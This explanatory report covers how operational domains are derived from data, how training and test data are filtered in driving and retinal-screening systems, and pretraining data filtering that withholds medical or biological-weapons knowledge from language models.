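Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use similar bumps to derive an ODD from data. They want the same records to produce the same boundary, regardless of their order, so that certification authorities can check it. They exclude neural-network detectors because a learned detector would need its own training and safety assurance, and even its own ODD.

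Their method gives each retained record xᵢ a local affinity, which is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines these values into one affinity for any condition x:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

The matrix Σᵢ holds the squared width of the kernel along each parameter. If we treat each αᵢ as an independent probability that record i covers the condition, α is the probability that at least one record does. The condition is inside the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

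The table applies this formula to the earlier example, with a width of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, and adds two more queries.

| Boundary | Query 2.5 | Query 8 | Query 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or hull (1 to 15) | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Leverage (threshold 0.75) | 0.245, accepts | 0.125, accepts | 0.522, accepts |
| Kernel affinity (threshold 0.5) | 0.994, accepts | 0.0007, refuses | 0.011, refuses |

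In practice the method sets the widths from the spacing of the data. Let d̃ be the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, N the number of records, and d the distance along one parameter between a record and its own nearest neighbour. The squared width along that parameter is

σ² = (κ − λ) exp(−d/d̃) + λ, with κ = d̃² ln N

where λ is a tiny lower limit that keeps the arithmetic stable. Records in crowded areas get wide kernels that bridge the gaps between neighbours, and isolated records get narrow ones. A record five median gaps from its neighbour along a parameter has about a seventh of the width of a record one gap away. For the eight training values, the rule gives a width of 0.87, close to the 1 in the table.

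Repeated records would distort this calculation because they shrink the measured spacing and their small contributions add up. With the width fixed at 1, repeating each of the eight values 2,000 times would raise the affinity at 8 from 0.0007 to 0.74, and the empty gap would count as inside the boundary. Christensen and colleagues therefore merge records that the recording equipment could not tell apart.

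Developers may also have records of conditions that must stay outside the boundary. If the affinity at any of these points exceeds a set limit, the software narrows the kernel that contributes most and checks again. The team proves that this process always ends, but it guarantees exclusion only at the recorded points, so an unsafe region without such records can remain inside the boundary.

### Setting the threshold

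The developers reserve some valid records for setting the threshold, ζ, and never use them as kernel centres. They also choose ε, the share of valid conditions they are willing to refuse. The software computes the affinity of each of the N_cal reserved records and sets ζ to the k-th lowest value, where k is ε(N_cal + 1) rounded down. For example, with 999 reserved records and ε = 0.01, ζ is the tenth-lowest affinity.

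If a future valid record comes from the same source as the reserved records, it is equally likely to take any place in their order, so its probability of falling below ζ is at most ε. Setting ε to 1% requires at least 99 reserved records.

In tests on three synthetic regions, the boundary refused 0.6% to 1.1% of valid points when the target was 1%, and 9.9% to 10.4% when the target was 10%. The procedure controls the false-alarm rate, a in the risk equation, but does not guarantee any limit on the missed-detection rate, m. The boundary also refused 93.6% to 99.8% of the points outside the region, which is encouraging but was measured only on simple shapes.

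### Tests on synthetic shapes

Christensen and colleagues compared several methods on five regions whose true boundaries they knew. Four were two-dimensional: a square with one corner cut off by a straight line, a ring, two separate discs and a banana-shaped band. The fifth was a five-dimensional region with several constraints. Each method received 1,000 points from inside the region and then ranked 100,000 test points from a box twice as wide as the region's parameter ranges.

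The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted points that are truly inside the boundary, and recall is the share of inside points that the method accepts. Each score covers all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Cut square | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
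| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Kernel affinity | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Distance to nearest training points | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |

The one-class support vector machine did well on the two discs but hardly better than the hull on the banana. The team tried nine combinations of settings and kept the one with the largest average margin on the training data. The low score on the banana may therefore be due more to this way of choosing the width than to the method itself.

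The kernel affinity handled all four flat shapes, but a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of a few bell-shaped clouds, ranked points better on every region. The plain distance to nearby training points scored within 0.002 of the affinity each time. Christensen and colleagues recommend the affinity because it is reproducible, has a bounded score and can exclude known bad points, and they do not claim that it ranks points better. The distance measure is also reproducible, so the main reasons to use the more elaborate formula are its bounded score and its way of excluding bad points.

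### Tests on collision avoidance

The aviation test used recorded states from two simplified collision-avoidance systems, which advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The vertical system advises on climbing and descending. It had 622,110 records described by relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. The horizontal system advises on turning left or right and had 385,925 records with seven parameters.

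The team compared the computed boundaries with the declared ODDs of both systems, using a million test points for each. Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold. With the threshold set to refuse 10% of valid records, recall was 0.59 for the vertical system and 0.46 for the horizontal one, so the computed boundaries refused about 41% and 54% of the test points that the declared ODDs allowed.

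Both declared ODDs are boxes, with no relations between parameters, so the test cannot show whether the method recovers such relations from flight data. High precision is also easy, because a point close to a recorded state is nearly always inside the box. The low recall is more informative. According to Christensen and colleagues, large parts of the boxes contained no recorded states. Two random samples of only 5,000 vertical records gave the same recall as the full set at the loosest threshold, 0.63, so more records of the same kind would have filled little of the empty space.

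In another experiment the team cut a hole in the vertical data by removing every state with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds until closest approach, then tested points from inside the hole. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the kernel boundary accepted 4.2%. When the team gave the software the removed records as conditions to keep outside, the kernel boundary accepted 0.55%. This is good evidence that the method excludes a hole that developers know about and have recorded densely. However, the adjustment used 62,192 records, far more than most developers will have for a dangerous condition.

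### Sparse data and the choice of width

The team also proves that the computed region approaches the true one as the number of records grows. The proof assumes at least two parameters and records drawn independently and evenly from the whole true region. Operational data are rarely drawn this way, and even when they are, convergence is slow with many parameters. The typical gap between neighbouring records shrinks as N^(−1/n) for N records and n parameters, so halving the gap takes four times as many records with two parameters and 128 times as many with seven, the number in the horizontal system.

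The kernel width determines whether the boundary includes those gaps. In the example with eight values, widening the kernels from 1 to 4 raises the affinity at 8 to 0.99, so the boundary includes the gap. Narrowing them to 0.25 lowers the affinity at 2.5 to 0.25, so the boundary excludes a value halfway between two training points. With a fixed width, extra data can make the boundary worse, because many small contributions add up outside the true region. In one synthetic test, the boundary's furthest overshoot grew from 1.0 to 3.4 units with a fixed width as records accumulated, but shrank to 0.1 with calibrated widths.

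Calibrated widths did not solve the problem in five dimensions. At a threshold of 0.5, the boundary accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. The overlap score was at most 0.03 with the standard rule but reached 0.59 with narrower kernels. Calibrating the threshold brings false alarms back to their target. The team also suggests making the width depend on the number of parameters, but leaves the exact rule to future work.

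The kernels also model neighbouring records as varying independently along each parameter. They can stretch along the axes but cannot tilt, so they fit poorly where two parameters rise together, as in the relations that are most important for an ODD to capture. With 1,000 records from a narrow band, the overlap score was 0.92 when the band lay along an axis and 0.74 when it was steeply tilted.

The distance between two inputs can be misleading. For example, the horizontal system's kernels treat bearings of 179° and −179° as 358° apart, although the two directions differ by 2°.

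### Parameters that the data do not reveal

No calculation can place a limit on a quantity that nobody recorded, such as air temperature in the take-off example. Kaakai and colleagues add that a missing parameter can also make a valid condition look like an outlier. Collecting more records with the same columns does not help, and neither does replacing a box with a kernel boundary, because the quantity is still missing from the data.

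A boundary can also omit a parameter that was recorded. In the vertical collision data, the other aircraft's vertical speed was always zero, so Christensen and colleagues removed it from the kernel calculation because a parameter that never varies causes numerical problems there. The resulting four-parameter boundary cannot exclude encounters in which the other aircraft is climbing, although the data contain none. A simple range check requiring a vertical speed of zero would have excluded them.

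### Near the data and still wrong

Of these boundaries, only leverage depends on the model, and only on the model's form. The kernel-based ODD would be the same for an accurate network and a badly trained one. It also includes any unsafe condition that developers recorded as valid. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it shows where operational data are dense, which does not establish that operation there is safe, and they offer it as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

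Models in chemistry can fail close to their training data. Aliphatic esters, a common class of organic compounds, have a narcotic effect on aquatic organisms, and adding a halogen atom such as chlorine to a simple hydrocarbon chain does not change this type of effect. But a halogen next to the ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule react with large biological molecules, which drastically increases its toxicity. The molecule's descriptors may still lie well within the training ranges. The OECD guidance therefore warns that a chemical with low leverage can be outside the domain, and that even predictions inside the domain may be unreliable.

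The OECD framework has assessors judge the reliability of each prediction separately from whether the chemical falls within the model's domain, for instance by checking how the model performed on similar substances. In 2005, Dimitrov and colleagues proposed a staged check that includes some of this reliability assessment in the definition of the domain. It tests the ranges of physical and chemical properties, then structural similarity to chemicals that the model predicted correctly, then the reactive groups thought to cause the effect, and then whether the body might convert the chemical into something more active. A chemical has to pass all four stages, so the model gives usable predictions for fewer chemicals.

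## Filtering training data for perception, driving and medical imaging

A computed boundary describes the cases developers already have. Developers can also use it, or the written operating envelope, to decide which cases a component should learn from. In perception, driving and medical imaging, developers usually filter training data to improve accuracy inside the envelope, whereas language-model developers often filter it to withhold knowledge.

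### From envelope to training set

Developers start by turning the envelope into an inclusion rule that each record passes or fails. For Dario and colleagues' runway detector, the rule would consist of the six geometric ranges and would keep 7,868 of the LARD training images. A rule can use only recorded quantities. The LARD records do not cover fog, so developers would have to inspect each image, by eye or with another classifier, to exclude foggy scenes.

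Developers next remove corrupt and ambiguous records. A corrupt record can pass the inclusion rule, as the wrongly scaled altitude does in Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, so developers need a second source for the same quantity to catch it. An ambiguous record's correct label is in doubt, as when two specialists disagree about a retinal photograph. Deleting corrupt records does no harm, because the network would learn a false relation from them. But ambiguous records are often valid, difficult cases, and similar ones will occur in service whether or not the network has trained on them.

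Removing records leaves gaps in the data, so developers check for them. They can divide each parameter into bands and count the records in every combination of bands. Six parameters with three bands each give 729 combinations, so 7,868 images spread evenly would put about 11 in each. Real collections are uneven, and some combinations will be empty. Developers can then collect or simulate more cases, or shrink the envelope, as the developers in the take-off example did.

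Finally, the inclusion rule has to run on inputs in service, and the system needs another way to handle the inputs it rejects. Developers can easily skip this step because training works without it.

Suppose developers train a retinal classifier to answer either "disease" or "no disease", and delete every blurred photograph from the training set. The classifier will still give one of those two answers when it receives a blurred photograph in use. Blur can hide the tiny, earliest signs of diabetic eye disease and make the eye look healthy. The classifier is then likely to answer "no disease", and the patient goes home. The filter did not prevent this error and may have made it more likely, as with the deleted Chinese road signs.

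Some filtering rules cannot work in service because they need information that is unavailable for new inputs. Dropping records on which experts disagree requires the experts' labels, and dropping the records with the largest prediction errors requires the correct answers. Developers who filter in this way need a separate check that can recognise the same kinds of case from the input alone.

### Rare cases that look like errors

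Cleaning software often deletes outliers because faulty records tend to lie far from the rest of the data. Rare but legitimate cases are outliers too. For example, high leverage can justify excluding a chemical under the OECD guidance, but leverage alone is not enough to determine whether the record is a mistake.

A filter can remove most of the rare cases in a dataset while deleting little of the data overall. Suppose a driving dataset has a million records, of which 1,000 show a rare condition, such as an overturned lorry. A filter that drops 1% of the ordinary records and 60% of the rare ones deletes 9,990 ordinary records and 600 rare ones, about 1% of the data. A developer who looks only at that percentage would think little had been lost, but only 400 rare cases remain, and their share of the data has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500.

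Filtering also makes testing less informative. If the developers set aside a tenth of the filtered data, the test set will hold about 40 rare cases instead of 100. Even if the component gets all 40 right, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 7% of such cases. A perfect score on 100 cases would have lowered that limit to 3%.

The deleted records are the best place to look for the problem. In this example, rare cases make up nearly 6% of the deleted records but only 0.04% of the kept ones, so someone who checks 100 deleted records should find five or six. Developers can then tag the condition and compare each record only with others that share the tag. They can also require a known fault, such as a failed sensor, for each deletion, rather than just an unusual value.

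Unusual cases can be the most useful to add to training data. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. They then added 500 arrangements from a pool of 2,500 with higher energies than the training data. In their more accurate models, choosing the 500 arrangements with the least certain predictions gave an error 2.3 to 2.5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom lower than choosing 500 at random. The error before this extra training was about 59 meV per atom. The uncertain arrangements were mostly at the high-energy end of the pool, where an outlier filter would probably have cut first. Accuracy on ordinary low-energy arrangements improved slightly less than with random selection, by about 0.15 meV per atom.

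### Lane-following data and recovery from error

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early driving system from NVIDIA, a network that turned images from a front-facing camera directly into steering commands. By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving, labelled with the type of road, the weather and the driver's activity. To teach the network to follow a lane, they kept only the footage in which the driver was staying in one and discarded lane changes and turns. They also raised the proportion of curves, because most driving is straight and would have biased the network towards going straight. They collected data by day and at night and in fog, snow and rain, so the filter did not limit the network to good weather.

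On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. That figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, which the filter had removed from the training data. In simulation, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds. If interventions on the road took as long, 98% would mean about one every five minutes.

The filter relied on labels for what the human driver was doing, and those labels do not exist when the network is driving. The network still outputs a steering command at a junction. In a test car, the person behind the wheel can enforce the limit by taking over before the turn. A product without an attentive driver would need another way to enforce it, such as a map or a detector.

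Even the lane-following footage contained few examples of steering back from the edge of the lane, because attentive drivers rarely drift there. A network that copies these drivers will still make small errors. Each error moves the car to a position slightly less like the training data, where another error is more likely. Bojarski and colleagues warn that a network trained only on human driving would let the car slowly drift off the road.

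A simple model shows how much recovery from mistakes matters. Let ε be the chance of a first mistake at each step and T the number of steps in a journey. If the car corrects every mistake at once, the expected number of bad steps is εT. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is bad, and the expected number is roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the expected number is 0.1 with immediate recovery and nearly 50 with none.

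After deleting real footage that did not fit the task, the NVIDIA team had to add artificial examples of situations its drivers had almost never recorded. Cameras on either side of the central camera recorded how the road would look if the car were off-centre, and software generated further shifts and rotations. Each altered image was labelled with a steering command that would return the car to the correct position and direction within two seconds. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely distant, which distorted other cars, trees and buildings. The team reports that these distortions caused no great problem in training.

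Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had already proposed a more general remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Their method, DAgger, collects training examples from the situations that the learner itself gets into. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the policy that drives in round t is a mixture of the expert's policy π* and the learner's current policy π̂:

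π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

Here β_t is the expert's share of the control. The expert then labels every situation the mixture reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on these examples together with the data from all earlier rounds. If the learner tends to drift left, the next training set will contain positions too far to the left, labeled with the expert's corrections.

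DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. Crashes in a video game are harmless, but on a public road it would be dangerous to let a half-trained network share control, and experts would have to label situations that they did not drive into themselves. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) reduces the amount of data needed. Its algorithm tests the network on different classes of trajectory and collects new examples only for the classes on which the network does badly.

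Data selection for driving now also includes choosing the recordings that add the most to training. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares its method, MOSAIC, with several alternatives. With a selection budget of 2,400, MOSAIC had an overall driving score of 90.3, compared with 89.4 for random selection. Coreset selection, which picks examples that together represent the whole collection, scored 89.8. Selecting the examples the model was least certain about scored 88.9, lower than random selection.

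That last result is the opposite of what Tolloso and colleagues found for molecules, so the most uncertain cases may not always be the best to add. Molecular energies come from exact, repeatable calculations, whereas a network can be uncertain about a road scene because the recording is poor. This may explain the difference, but the comparison does not test it. MOSAIC's advantage is less than one point, and an average score cannot show how the selected data affected performance in rare situations.

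### Unreadable images, from trial to clinic

In medical screening, each input that a filter excludes belongs to a patient who still needs a diagnosis. The best-documented example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. A separate algorithm checks image quality before the diagnostic algorithm runs, a step missing from the blurred-photograph example. It assesses the focus, colour balance and exposure of four photographs and how much of the retina they show.

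The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices in 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss or earlier laser treatment of the retina. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. If the system rejected their images, they could make up to three attempts, widen the patient's pupils with drops, and then make up to three more. Of the 852 patients for whom experts completed a reference diagnosis, the system still rejected the images of 33 (3.9%), ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy.

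The published accuracy covers the other 819 patients. How the refused patients change it depends on what a clinic does with them:

| How the 33 refused patients count | Patients with disease whom the system caught | Patients without disease whom it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Sent to a specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| Sent home | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

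The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that also corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. Leaving out refused patients hardly changes the share of disease the system catches if they all see a specialist, but that share drops by about four percentage points if they go home without a follow-up.

Another 40 patients lacked a reference diagnosis, which brought the number of patients left out of the analysis to 73. Nearly half of these 73 had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the patients in the analysis.

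In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used a Google retinal screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

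Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses lost time retaking or editing images, and some believed the follow-up visits were unnecessary because the rejected scans showed no disease. In this case, the system also applied the quality rule from training in the clinic, which kept poor images away from the diagnostic model, but rejecting an image only protects patients who attend the follow-up visit.

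The system's accuracy on readable images was not the main problem. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, another Google-funded study in Thailand, 79.2% of the system's positive results and 95.5% of its negative results were correct, compared with 75.6% and 92.4% for retina specialists. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, puts the share of rejected images in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

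A German study found that IDx-DR rejected images from far more patients than it had in its trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital. Examiners could not take a usable photograph of 92 patients (10.5%), and the system rejected the images of another 228 (26.1%). The remaining 555 patients (63.4%) received a result.

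The study's protocol explains much of the difference. The researchers did not dilate patients' pupils or retake photographs after the system had rejected a set. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients completed the imaging on the first attempt, close to the German figure, and most of the rest completed it with the help of retakes and eye drops. The German patients were also a broader group, aged 8 to 92, and some had already received treatment for retinal disease.

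As in the trial, patients without a result differed systematically from those with one. Patients with a result had a mean age of 46, compared with 61 for those whose images the system rejected and 64 for those without usable photographs. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no usable photograph. Rejections also fell as staff gained experience. The system rejected images from 46.9% of a medical student's patients on the student's first day of taking photographs and from none by the fourth day, although this pattern comes from a single examiner with 86 patients.

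A system can also reject too few images. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. They counted a visit as flagged if the system found disease, could not assess the images or failed technically. Human graders would examine only the flagged visits, and the rest would count as free of disease.

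Human graders had called 5,622 of these visits ungradable. The study does not list how many of them each system flagged, but its other figures are enough to work it out. The system from MONA.health, for example, flagged 84.2% of the 24,479 visits with referable disease (disease serious enough for referral). With the ungradable visits added to that group, the share fell to 75.2%. MONA must therefore have flagged only about 36% of the ungradable visits. The same calculation for all eight systems gives the middle column:

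| System | Flagged, of visits with referable disease | Flagged, of ungradable visits (calculated) | Flagged, of visits without referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 96% | 39.8% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 84% | 69.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 77% | 60.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 65% | 44.0% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 56% | 25.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 56% | 24.6% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 51% | 19.1% |
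| MONA | 84.2% | 36% | 13.5% |

MONA would have removed about 3,600 visits from the queue even though human graders could not read the images. Some of those patients were probably healthy, and software may be able to read some images that people cannot. But the English programme sends patients with ungradable images for further review because nobody can rule out disease. Most of the systems often answered as if these patients had no disease, like the classifier in the blurred-photograph example. The systems that flagged the most ungradable visits also tended to flag many patients without referable disease, so catching unreadable images this way can create a lot of extra work for human graders.

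### Filtered test sets

When developers apply a filter to the test set as well as the training set, the reported error covers only the cases that passed. This error estimates e_in in the risk equation, the failure rate inside the envelope, and excludes inputs from outside the envelope. It can make a component look better than it will be in service, unless the same filter also screens the inputs in service.

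Tolloso and colleagues used such a filter in their work on molecules. In one experiment, they trained on the lower-energy half of each molecule's arrangements and tested on higher-energy ones. In a few test arrangements, two atoms were closer together than any pair in the training data. So the team found the smallest distance between atoms anywhere in the training and validation data, then excluded every test arrangement with a smaller one. In each of five random splits of the data, this rule removed 13 to 16 of the 5,000 high-energy test arrangements, or about 0.3%.

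They justify the exclusion by noting that their main error measure averages squared errors, so one enormous error can dominate the result for a whole test set. In an invented example, if 4,985 arrangements have a root-mean-square error of 60 meV per atom and the other 15 are each wrong by 2,000, the overall error is 125. Removing those 15, which are 0.3% of the cases, lowers it to 60. The team regards such compressed arrangements as outside the models' domain of validity, and therefore as poor evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates they wanted to compare. Their rule uses only the positions of the atoms, not the predictions or errors, and within each split it removes the same arrangements for every model.

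This is a good defence of the comparison between models, because the rule cannot favour a model based on its errors. It gives less reason to rely on the reported errors in practice, because all the test metrics exclude the compressed arrangements and readers cannot see how much the filter lowers them. The reported errors apply to a model used with a distance check. This check would be easy to build, since software can compare the smallest distance between atoms in a new arrangement with one stored number before running the model. Without the check, users should expect larger errors whenever atoms come too close.

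In the experiment with 500 added arrangements, the team also removed one of about 2,500 test arrangements after inspecting the results, because their more accurate set of models had failed catastrophically on it. They disclose this, but a user could not make the same exclusion without knowing the correct energy. Elsewhere they kept an arrangement that had a large effect on the error in one split, and explained the wide error bar it caused. Because they kept it, readers can learn that the models' own uncertainty estimate had ranked it as the least certain of 5,000.

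Reporting results with and without the excluded cases avoids the problem. Hunfeld and colleagues reported both for IDx-DR. Its grade exactly matched an eye specialist's examination for 54.2% of the patients who received a result, but for only 34.2% of all the patients a specialist examined. The higher figure omits more than a third of the patients, while the lower one counts every refusal as a mismatch, which is harsh if a refused patient then sees a specialist.

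## Filtering the training data of language models

A language model reads text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers can limit a runway detector to certain distances and angles, but a language model's input has no such parameters. Any string of characters is a valid input, and people can ask about the same subject in many ways, including in another language or as part of a story. Banning certain words doesn't help much, because a word like "virus" can mean an illness or malicious software.

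Some developers therefore set the limit by subject. They delete text about a chosen subject before pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a very large collection of documents. The usual targets are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Ideally, the model learns nothing about the removed subject and as much as it otherwise would about everything else.

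### Filters for quality

Developers also filter pretraining data for quality, deleting spam, garbled pages and repeated text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether large models need these filters. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the data many times, and measured the loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

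The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with four of the filtered versions than with the full sample, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample eventually gave the lowest loss. Some of the larger models also improved when the team added web pages with their words in random order.

Mohri and colleagues project that training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would begin to outperform training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ computing operations, which is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They expect quality filters to remain useful while computing power is scarce.

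Their result has little direct bearing on containment, because they measured how well models predict general text, and a developer who withholds a subject accepts worse predictions on it. If large models learn something from almost any text, that is a reason to remove hazardous text. But large models learned even from the shuffled pages, which kept little more than a record of which words appear together, so they may also learn from fragments of text on a hazardous subject that a filter misses.

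### How a subject filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter that researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute designed to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. For the first stage, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this screen and stayed in the collection without further checks.

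A keyword screen cannot distinguish a paper on modifying a pathogen from a page on kitchen hygiene that mentions one. The documents it flags can go to a classifier, a smaller language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is hazardous, and the software deletes documents above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Because the keyword screen handles most documents, the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

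Deleting whole documents is imprecise because many documents mix subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from a collection of educational web pages and found that only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical. Deleting the flagged pages would have discarded a lot of non-medical text and left many medical sentences on other pages.

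Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model sees medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Token removal includes loss masking and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Loss masking alone keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medicine from them.

### Removing medicine token by token

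Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show such abilities. Their definition of medicine covered diagnosis, treatment, drugs, human physiology and virology, but left out psychiatry and public health. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject.

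They first needed labels for individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features people can describe, to find 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to adjacent tokens with weaker activations, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would be labelled medical. Running this tool on all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to reproduce its labels. On web pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

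Their main measure of the filter's effect is a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model took C_f operations to train and reached a certain loss on medical text. Rathi and Radford estimate C_b, the number of operations with which a model trained on unfiltered data would reach the same loss. The slowdown is

S = C_f / C_b

For the largest model, the slowdown S was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document removal. So after token removal, the model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown increased with model size for both methods.

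The 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller proportional change in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation and the exponent is illustrative, a slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model's loss is 56% higher than that of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation. A slowdown of 30 means it is 19% higher.

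The larger figure is also less certain. Rathi and Radford estimate C_b from a line through the results of their unfiltered models. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model took roughly 900 times as much computation to train as the 61-million-parameter one, by the usual rule for estimating it. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore appears to depend on extending the line below the smallest model they trained.

Question-and-answer tests support the main finding without this extrapolation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or non-science subjects. Another language model judged the models' free-form answers to consumers' health questions. Token filtering reduced the correctness of these answers tenfold according to one passage in the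 paper and up to twentyfold according to another. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

To compare the methods at equal strength, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at different thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to the models' performance on biology. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so developers cannot save much work by filtering only the final stages of training.

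### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse hazardous requests, but someone else can undo that training. The researchers reasoned that knowledge a model never acquired would be much harder to bring out.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. For the model with the strongest filter, they deleted every document that the keyword screen caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version of the filter used the classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the screen had caught, which cut the share removed in that stage to 5.0%. The results therefore come mostly from the keyword screen, since the classifier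 affected only the last 50 billion tokens of one version.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others.

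In that second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

They also mixed false documents about the subject into the training data, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology writing, even if false, helped the models guess what a correct answer looks like.

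Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on factual knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that developers can withhold precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge. Their models were weak for their size, and a multiple-choice test of facts does not measure whether a model could help someone carry out a plan.

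### What developers disclose

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and tested them on WMDP questions. Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. The effect on WMDP accuracy was small, and even the unfiltered model scored only modestly above chance.

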